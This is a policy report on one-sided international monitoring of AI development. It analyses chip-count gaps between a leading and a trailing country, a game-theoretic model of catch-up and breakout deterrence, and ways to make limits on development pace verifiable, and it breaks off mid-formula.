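# One-sided monitoring of AI development: how a country with little computing power could check the leader's pace, and what benefits could be traded for it

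## What a one-sided monitoring agreement is

A one-sided monitoring agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between countries in which one party is subject to all or most of the checking. In this report, that party is the leader, which has the most advanced AI systems and the most computing power, and the checks are for the benefit of a follower that trails it on both counts. The leader agrees to keep its pace, meaning the speed at which its most capable systems improve, within an agreed limit, and outside inspectors confirm that it does. Pace includes systems that the leader uses internally and has never released, so a follower cannot determine it from public products alone. The agreement may also include benefit-sharing, in which one party gives another access to AI systems, chips, knowledge or income from AI. The United States is currently the leader and China the closest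 follower, but the design does not depend on those two countries.

### Basic terms

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training by processing large amounts of data. Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer questions or write software. Training and inference both need compute, which means either the chips that train and run AI or the number of operations those chips perform. A chip count alone does not reveal the pace of AI development, because serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research all use the same hardware (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

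Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, does this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second at eight-bit precision by the H100's.

The frontier is the set of the most capable current models. Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone with enough chips run or modify them. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, through routes such as published weights, research papers, hiring and theft.

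Verification means checking a stated claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples of such claims: that certain compute does only inference and no training, that the model running on it has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the state making the claim the Prover and the institution assessing it the Verifier. The claim has to concern something that leaves evidence. Inspectors could in principle check a promise about where particular chips are and how they are used, but they could not check a state's promise that it does not intend to gain a military advantage.

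A country may honestly describe every declared site (a data centre that it has reported and opened to verification) and still run another one in secret. The Oxford report therefore gives a supporting role to unilateral verification, in which a state uses satellites, intelligence and similar means without the other country's help. Spying can reveal a great deal, but it usually provides limited detail. It is unlikely to give steady access to all the computations in a rival's data centres, which requires the Prover's cooperation.

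### How it differs from similar arrangements

Arms control has mostly relied on reciprocal monitoring, in which each party verifies the other under the same rules. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Each side accepted the intrusion partly because it got the same access in return. Under a one-sided agreement, the monitored country gets no such access, so it needs another reason to accept inspection.

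Domestic auditing is meant to inform a country's own government and public, not a foreign government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, mainly require large developers to disclose information about their safety policies and report serious incidents to the government. These laws give foreign governments no right of access, and little reassurance if the leading country's government wants to speed up development. Domestic auditing and international monitoring can still use the same methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors sit inside AI companies with read-only access to their logs, code and messages. A government could start this at home, and it would become international verification once inspectors from the other country joined.

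A leader could also publish information about its models and chips. Voluntary disclosure is much less of a burden on the leader than inspection, but the leader chooses what to include and can stop at any time. The follower has no agreed way to ask about what is missing.

### Who restrains itself and whom inspectors check

Discussions of AI agreements often treat two separate questions as one: who must restrain itself, and who must accept checks. The answers can combine in four ways.

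| Who restrains itself | Whom inspectors check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Both parties | The United States and China cap training and inspect each other's laboratories |
| Both parties | One party | Both cap training, but inspectors visit only the leader's data centres |
| One party | One party | Non-nuclear states renounce the bomb, and inspectors visit their nuclear facilities |
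| One party | Both parties | The leader alone slows down, but both open their data centres so that each can follow the size of the gap |

One-sided monitoring covers both rows in which only one country is inspected, but the bargains in those rows differ. If both countries accept limits but only the leader is inspected, the leader has to judge the follower's compliance from outside. If only the leader accepts limits, the follower has no limit to break, and the leader gives up some of its advantage for as long as the agreement lasts.

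Nuclear safeguards are the best-known case of checks that run mostly one way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) describes how nonproliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Five of the ten are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that may keep their weapons, and the other five belong to no such treaty. The committed states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. The system shows that states will sometimes accept unequal inspection over a long period. But it is a weaker precedent for monitoring an AI leader than it looks, because nuclear inspectors go mainly to countries without the weapon. AI inspectors would go to the country that is ahead, which is also likely to be the one best able to refuse.

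American officials have tended to start from the opposite worry. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an instance of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing that an adversary will keep its side of a deal. Vance's concern is mainly whether China would also stop. How to check is a separate question, and the method could be inspectors, satellites or a count of imported chips. Restraint can also be uneven. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who has suggested agreements with "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints"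 on American capabilities. That formula does not specify which country's laboratories would be inspected.

### The size of the gap

How far ahead the leader is depends heavily on what one counts. The latest figures for chips come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In October 2026, it used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, roughly seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes chips that China makes itself.

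Six months earlier, the same institute had put China's share at about half that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025. The April figure left out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. It then added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data. Smuggling could explain much of the difference between the two shares. If the world total is around 20 million H100-equivalents, 5% is 1 million, and adding the median smuggling estimate raises that to nearly 1.7 million, or 8%. The remaining difference may come from the newer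 method, which tracks chips by destination instead of by owner.

Rented compute is a much larger unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. At the upper bound, they would have several times more compute than the chips inside the country provide. Two writers at ChinaTalk arrived at much lower totals. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access and got about 2.7 million; the other worked backwards from the workloads of China's AI industry and got about 2.8 million. The similarity is mildly reassuring, though the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork. Rented chips differ from owned ones in a way that matters for a monitoring agreement, because the leader has some power to count them or cut off access to them when an American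 cloud company owns them.

Older comparisons deserve more caution. The unsigned web page *US vs China* lists 850,000 American H100-equivalents and 110,000 Chinese ones in March 2025, but the underlying dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's infrastructure is public.

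The trend depends a good deal on American export policy. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Large legal sales of advanced American chips would cut the advantage to about two to one. Such sales are a real possibility. Janet Egan, who helped write a think-tank report on the rules for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress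 and that the new rule would ease it significantly.

Spending is also lopsided, although comparable totals are harder to find. American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and according to Astral Codex Ten, China has no equivalent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, earn together from AI.

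The gap in model capability looks far smaller. Stanford's AI Index 2026, as *US vs China* relays it, puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Estimates of the lead in time vary more widely. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes four to eight months, a range that Gan uses for an illustrative scenario, not as a measurement. Percentage points on a test do not convert neatly into months, so these figures may conflict less than they seem to. Public rankings also omit the systems that leading companies run only in-house, which are the ones a follower worried about pace would most want to know about.

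### Where the idea comes from

Work on verifying AI development is only a few years old. Amodo traces the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Baker's study of nuclear precedents followed in 2023. By 2025 the proposals had become more concrete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft agreement and argues that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but concedes that the political will is missing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for a joint American and Chinese pause, is reciprocal, and so is whole-lab inspection.

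Proposals to share the benefits of AI have developed alongside this work. The Oxford report treats knowledge transfers, chips, access to models and cash payments as possible subjects of an international agreement, each with its own verification needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short science brief, suggests that a verification system could help spread AI technology and its benefits more evenly. A more ambitious proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calls for a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier, so that both countries would have the best systems.

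There seems to be no published proposal to monitor only the leader. Perhaps the closest is Gan's model, which gives the leader and follower different positions but has both pay for and submit to the same intensity of monitoring. A one-sided agreement therefore has to be put together from work on related arrangements. Most of the inspection techniques can come from reciprocal schemes, since the Oxford report's roles of Prover and Verifier already describe checking in one direction at a time. Nuclear safeguards offer experience with unequal obligations, and the literature on benefit-sharing suggests what could be exchanged. The political argument for reciprocal schemes does not carry over. AI Frontiers expects China to have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed down and offered a reciprocal audit, but that prediction may not hold without the reciprocity.

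### Who could do the monitoring

The Verifier could be the follower itself, a group of middle powers, or an international body. The follower has the strongest motive to look carefully, and its government would trust the findings, but it also has the most to gain from any secrets its inspectors pick up. A group of middle powers, meaning countries with technical expertise but no frontier programme, might be easier for the leader to admit, though the follower would have to believe that the group could resist pressure from the leader. An international body, similar to the inspectorate that checks nuclear material, can build up expertise and permanent staff, but it takes time to set up, and powerful members may try to steer it. Mixed arrangements are also possible, such as an international team that includes a few of the follower's experts.

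### A running example

A simple example with invented numbers helps to compare the options. The leader has 10 million H100-equivalents, the follower has 1 million, and the follower's best systems are six months behind the leader's. The ten-to-one ratio is somewhat larger than in Epoch AI's latest figures for the United States and China, and the six-month lag is in the middle of the range that the AI Futures Project proposes.

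Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the leader's stock in the example would therefore be serving customers or doing work unrelated to frontier AI, and a tenth of that stock would equal everything the follower owns.

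## Deciding which side needs monitoring, and how much

Inspectors are unlikely to account for every chip in a country, so the choice of whom to monitor depends partly on what the chips they miss could do. If they miss the same percentage in both countries, far more compute goes uncounted in the leader's country than in the follower's. This is the simplest reason to concentrate on the leader, but how strong a reason it is depends on where the agreement sets its limit and how quickly the follower could catch up.

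### What a small share of the leader's chips can do

In the running example, the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 1 million. If inspectors lost track of 5% of the leader's chips, the missing 500,000 would equal half of the follower's stock. If they lost track of 5% of the follower's chips, only 50,000 would be missing. To limit the leader's missing chips to 50,000, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of its stock.

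Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, roughly 40% of an H100's rated peak at 16-bit precision. Over 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The leader's 500,000 missing chips could put about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations into a model, and the follower could reach about 3.1 × 10²⁷ by using every chip it owns. But the follower would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for three months, which would be easy to notice. The leader would still have 95% of its chips for ordinary business.

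Whether such a run would break an agreement depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally. Four prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations: 10²⁴ in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. At the speed assumed above, a country would need the following numbers of chips to reach each limit in 90 days.

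| Training limit (operations) | Chips needed | Share of the leader's stock | Share of the follower's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ | about 320,000 | 3.2% | 32% |

The chip counts favour monitoring the leader rather than the follower only at the highest limit. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a third of the follower's chips but only 3% of the leader's. At 10²⁴, either country would need only a few hundred chips, so the leader's tenfold advantage in chips hardly matters.

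The leader's chips also have relatively few owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could cover much of the leader's compute by dealing with a few companies.

Slowing the leader may slow the follower too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and less to steal. *America First*, an online essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI alone and claims that only one country in the world can produce a frontier model. That claim looks too strong given the small gap on public tests. But if the follower gets much of its progress from the leader's work, that would be enough to justify starting with the leader.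 In a model published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan explores what would follow from such dependence.

### How a follower catches up

The model places both countries on a capability index that runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and its progress accelerates along the way because better AI helps with research.

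The follower advances partly through its own research, which speeds up as its compute and its models improve. The rest of its progress comes from diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes in a month.

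Now suppose the leader stops. Diffusion is fast at first, when there is a lot to copy, and weakens as the gap narrows. Just before the follower draws level there is almost nothing left to copy, so its own research has to do the rest. If that research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment. The lead in the ordinary sense is the time the follower would need to close the gap at its current speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Catching up always takes longer than this, by a factor of (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks.

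Gan combines two estimates from the AI Futures Project: the United States leads by four to eight months, and China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead, the factor is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion would then supply 80% of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. In the full version of the model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. This share is the value that makes the model fit the two estimates, and nobody has measured it directly.

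A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. If it moves at a steady pace ν, the gap approaches (ν − a) / δ. The gap never closes completely as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the index first.

In Gan's full version, the leader can stay ahead by using only about 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. This overtaking threshold is low because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and because the model assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. A leader that stays just above the threshold keeps its lead but has almost no time to respond to a surprise,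 since the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks along with the gap.

### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause capability research, and works out when cheating would pay. In his example, each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances alone and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
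| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring makes cheating a gamble. Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while a country is cheating. The response window, w, is the time in which the other country can still answer the breakout. A cheater escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with the racing value of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

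m ≥ ξ / w

where ξ measures the temptation to cheat. In the example it equals ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)], or about 0.383.

With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. That standard is so low that inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. Cheating would no longer bring a net gain on average, but a country that tried it anyway would still have a 68% chance of going undetected through the window and succeeding. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, a government would need ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

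The countries in the example will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, inspectors would catch a breakout within 12 months only about half the time.

Gan applies the same monitoring intensity to both countries, so his results do not show which of them needs more monitoring. The formula can be extended by giving each country its own intensity. Suppose the follower had only 6 months to answer a breakout by the leader, while the leader had 12 months to answer one by the follower. Monitoring of the leader would then need to produce 0.383 / 6, or about 0.064, findings a month, twice as many as monitoring of the follower.

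The window for the leader's breakouts is plausibly shorter, because the leader starts from the frontier and has ten times as many chips to redirect. *Additional research for Plan A* relays a criticism by Tom Davidson that the Plan A scenario would accumulate "dry tinder", meaning compute that the rules keep away from capability research but that a country could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. In the running example, the leader has most of this compute.

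Monitoring the two countries at different intensities could also save an agreement that equal monitoring would make too expensive. If both countries had to accept monitoring at 0.064 findings a month, each would pay about 1.72, more than the 1.5 it gains. If the rate were 0.064 for the leader and 0.032 for the follower, and they split the bill equally, each would pay about 1.29. These figures assume that a unit of monitoring costs the same in both countries, but it could cost more in the leader's because the leader has more sites. The figures also exclude the damage from any secrets that inspectors leak.

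### Why the agreement has a time limit

During a pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and takes less time to catch up with the leader.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Will both countries pay? |
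|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The monitoring requirement reaches the ceiling of 0.056 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring needed. Each country's best model is still the same then as on the first day, so a government that followed only the capability gap would get no warning.

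The date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the date moves to month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect.

These dates depend on how fast the follower could catch up, because Gan fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. In a variant, the leader's window also shrinks as its chips accumulate. If a decisive advantage requires as much progress as the leader could initially make in 12 months at full speed, its window falls to 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 months after two, and the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. This variant is more informative about one-sided monitoring because the leader is the country being inspected. The monitoring intensity needed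 to deter it would roughly triple over two years, from 0.032 to 0.099 findings a month.

### When a breakout by the follower is decisive

How closely the follower needs to be watched depends on what it could gain by cheating. The calculations above treat being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day catches up with the paused leader after 12 months. But once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. Even if the leader noticed nothing and waited out the full 36-month pause, it would restart with far more compute than the follower and still reach the top of the index first, in month 39.6.

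If all that matters is who arrives first, a breakout by this follower would not decide the outcome, and monitoring it heavily achieves little. That changes if a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because the follower could use its better systems against the leader before either country reaches the top.

A follower with more compute would need much more monitoring. If it had as many chips as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month. That is well above the ceiling, so the agreement could not start at the example's prices.

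The running example falls between these cases. Gan's baseline follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, while the running example's follower has 10% of the leader's chips. If both countries devote the same share of their chips to research and use them equally well, the follower's own research would run at about 32% of the leader's speed, the square root of one tenth. With that figure, and with the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed unchanged, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 8.6 months. Deterrence would need about 0.045 findings a month at the start, and the agreement would last only until about month 6.

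The stronger follower could also reach the top of the index first. If it cheated undetected throughout a 36-month pause, it would get there around month 35, before the leader had restarted. With a 24-month pause, the leader would still get there first, in month 30 or 31. These results come from extending Gan's model and do not appear in his paper. They suggest that his reassuring result holds for a follower with very little research capacity, or for a fairly short pause. The real follower may be weaker than its chip count suggests, because it uses much of its compute to serve customers or uses it less efficiently, but the leader would need evidence of that.

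How much monitoring the follower needs also depends on its intentions. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means tolerating a lag of a year or two in models and trying to win on applications, such as factories and drones. A government with that strategy has less reason to gamble on a secret frontier project, but a long pause could change its mind by bringing the lead within reach.

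### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan presents his figures as a scenario, not as estimates of what the two countries can do. The main inputs come from the following sources.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | Judgements by the AI Futures Project |
| Leader's time from 0 to 1 on the index | 18 months | Worked example by the AI Futures Project |
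| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute, twice the speed | Assumed |
| Value of each outcome | 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 | Calculated from assumed stakes, costs and risks |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 times the intensity | Assumed |
| Window for a breakout by the leader | 12 months | Assumed |
| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | 81% | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |

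The values of the outcomes are particularly uncertain. They are based on a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race. The development scenario in the same paper puts the risk at about 2% with a 36-month pause and 80% with a race. If governments believed those figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to respond would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version, in which full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

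Other inputs matter less. Doubling the leader's 18 months to 36 moves the end date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Under all these changes, the monitoring requirement still rises as the response window shrinks, and the window still shrinks as compute grows. The particular dates are best read as illustrations.

### Problems with watching only the leader

A follower with few chips can still train a strong model, and it may be able to hide the chips it uses. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data and assumes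 that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try to hide its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The danger from such a site again depends on the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, but would need almost eight years for one of 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁷. Monitoring only the leader is therefore much safer if the limit is high.

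However, a high compute limit may not stay appropriate, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability as algorithms improve. An agreement therefore has to lower its limit over time to keep covering the same capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, countries that do not trust each other can no longer make agreements, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

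The same essay is more optimistic about the near future. It cites an estimate from Plan A that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the running example, a hidden 1.5% would be 15,000 chips in the follower's country, which would take over five years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. In the leader's country it would be 150,000 chips, which would take about six months. If inspectors are equally good at finding chips in both countries, the leader is still the greater concern.

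Diffusion creates a different problem, because it lets the follower catch up with a leader that has paused. In Gan's baseline, a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower passes it. The follower's participation adds little during that time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. Only a joint pause can safely last longer, and after 24 months it lowers the chance to 7%.

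Those percentages are based on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the index also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it is complete, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 94%, from 99% in a race. The most serious weakness of an agreement that restrains and inspects only the leader may be that it does nothing to prevent the follower's own accidents.

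Some limits on the leader increase the risk of catastrophe while the follower races. In the same simulations, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability. A rule that allocates 5% of the leader's compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout lowers the chance to 41%.

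The leader can weaken diffusion without inspecting the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 in Gan's baseline, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But some diffusion is very hard to prevent. Lawfare points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI then used it to take the lead. Stopping diffusion completely would also help less against a follower with more chips, such as the one in the running example, whose catch-up time would rise from about 8.6 months to just over 11.

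In practice, the leader may also not know how many chips the follower has. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The rest include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. In the running example, a million extra chips would increase the leader's stock by a tenth but double the follower's.

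Errors of this size are realistic, since Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is more than a million H100-equivalents wide. ChinaTalk's supply-side total for China is 2.7 million H100-equivalents. If the follower in the running example could use that many instead of 1 million, its catch-up time would fall to about 6.9 months. That is almost exactly the minimum for an agreement at Gan's prices, so an error in the chip count could determine whether the agreement is workable.

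The follower's stock can also grow suddenly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that delivery would quadruple the follower's stock in the running example and cut its catch-up time to a little over six months. The leader controls such exports and can prevent this, but it has less control over the follower's own chip production. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance.

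### When light checks on the follower are enough

Light checks would establish roughly how much compute the follower has without placing inspectors in its laboratories. They could use chip-factory and customs records, records of rented compute, and satellite searches for large sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on research, treats searching for covert projects as a separate task from monitoring declared organisations. A one-sided agreement could therefore include some searching in the follower's country, while most of the close monitoring takes place in the leader's.

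The most important condition is a large and stable difference in compute. At Gan's prices, an agreement cannot start if the follower has more than about a quarter of the leader's chips, assuming both use them the same way. The count does not have to be exact. If the follower declares 1 million H100-equivalents and the leader has 10 million, the checks would mainly have to rule out a hidden or rented stock of more than about 1.5 million. An agreement that lasts a year or more would need a wider margin and would have to cover new chips as well as existing ones.

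The training limit also has to be high enough that a hidden site could not reach it quickly. A limit of 10²⁷ operations probably meets this condition for now, but one of 10²⁵ does not. If the parties choose a low limit because they think smaller models are already dangerous, they need much closer checks in both countries.

Light checks are easier to justify if the leader can recover from a mistake. The leader should be able to restart within weeks of a finding, since each month of delay in Gan's example shortens the agreement by about four months. The pause should also be limited. In the running example, a leader that detected nothing would still arrive first after a pause of up to about two and a half years. This is reassuring only if the follower could not do serious harm while it was ahead.

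If the leader alone has agreed to a limit, light checks serve the narrower purpose of showing the leader how slowly it can go without losing its lead. It can stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the running example, matching that pace would take about 5% of the leader's compute, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same amount the follower would use if it devoted half of its stock to research.

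## Turning "pace" into a limit that can be checked

Inspectors cannot check a promise that "our systems will improve half as fast" because it does not specify anything they can measure. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments can turn such goals into concrete, checkable claims. For pace, the parties could limit what goes into AI research (inputs), what the resulting models can do (outputs), or how the research happens (process). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups measurements of the company's own progress in much the same way.

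| Limit | Who could count it | How it fails | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Inspectors, from factory and customs records and site visits | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips | Models improve while the count stays flat |
| Largest training run | Inspectors who can see computing logs | Developers split up a run or do more training after the main run | Models too strong for their declared training |
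| Share of compute for research | Company staff, who label each job | Staff label research as product work | Labels that do not match the code in a sample of jobs |
| Test scores | Evaluators with access to the models | The error is larger than the allowed rise, or developers hide their best models | A sudden jump when a hidden model appears |
| Task length | Evaluators, using human completion times | The tests run out of long tasks | Models complete almost every task |
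| Research topics | Inspectors who read documents and interview staff | Researchers describe banned work as something else | Whistleblowers, or progress with no approved source |
| AI's share of research | Company staff, or models that rate the work | The ratings do not translate into pace | Pace changes while the share stays the same |

### Limits on chips and training runs

Chips and operations are the easiest to count because both have agreed units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Once inspectors have confirmed the register, the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

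In the running example, a run of 10²⁷ operations spread over a year takes only 0.8% of the leader's chip-hours, so the register would have to account for more than 99% of that year's chip-hours. Exempting small sites would be risky because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

A fixed limit on training runs also becomes looser over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold each year, developers could train an equally good model with 10²⁴ operations about 15 months after R1, or nine months if it falls sixfold. At either rate, they could already train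 a new model as good as R1 without exceeding the limit.

A limit on the share of compute used for research would be closer to what the follower cares about, but measuring that share depends on how staff label their work. Anthropic calculated that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026. If work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so a different rule would have given a different share. According to Globaia, a website that collects data on AI, Anthropic later dropped a planned outside check of this split by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had not yet reached conclusions on the subject.

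### How algorithmic efficiency changes the limit

Effective compute takes better algorithms into account by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency. If the parties let effective compute grow by a factor g each year, and efficiency improves by a factor e, then physical compute has to change each year by the factor

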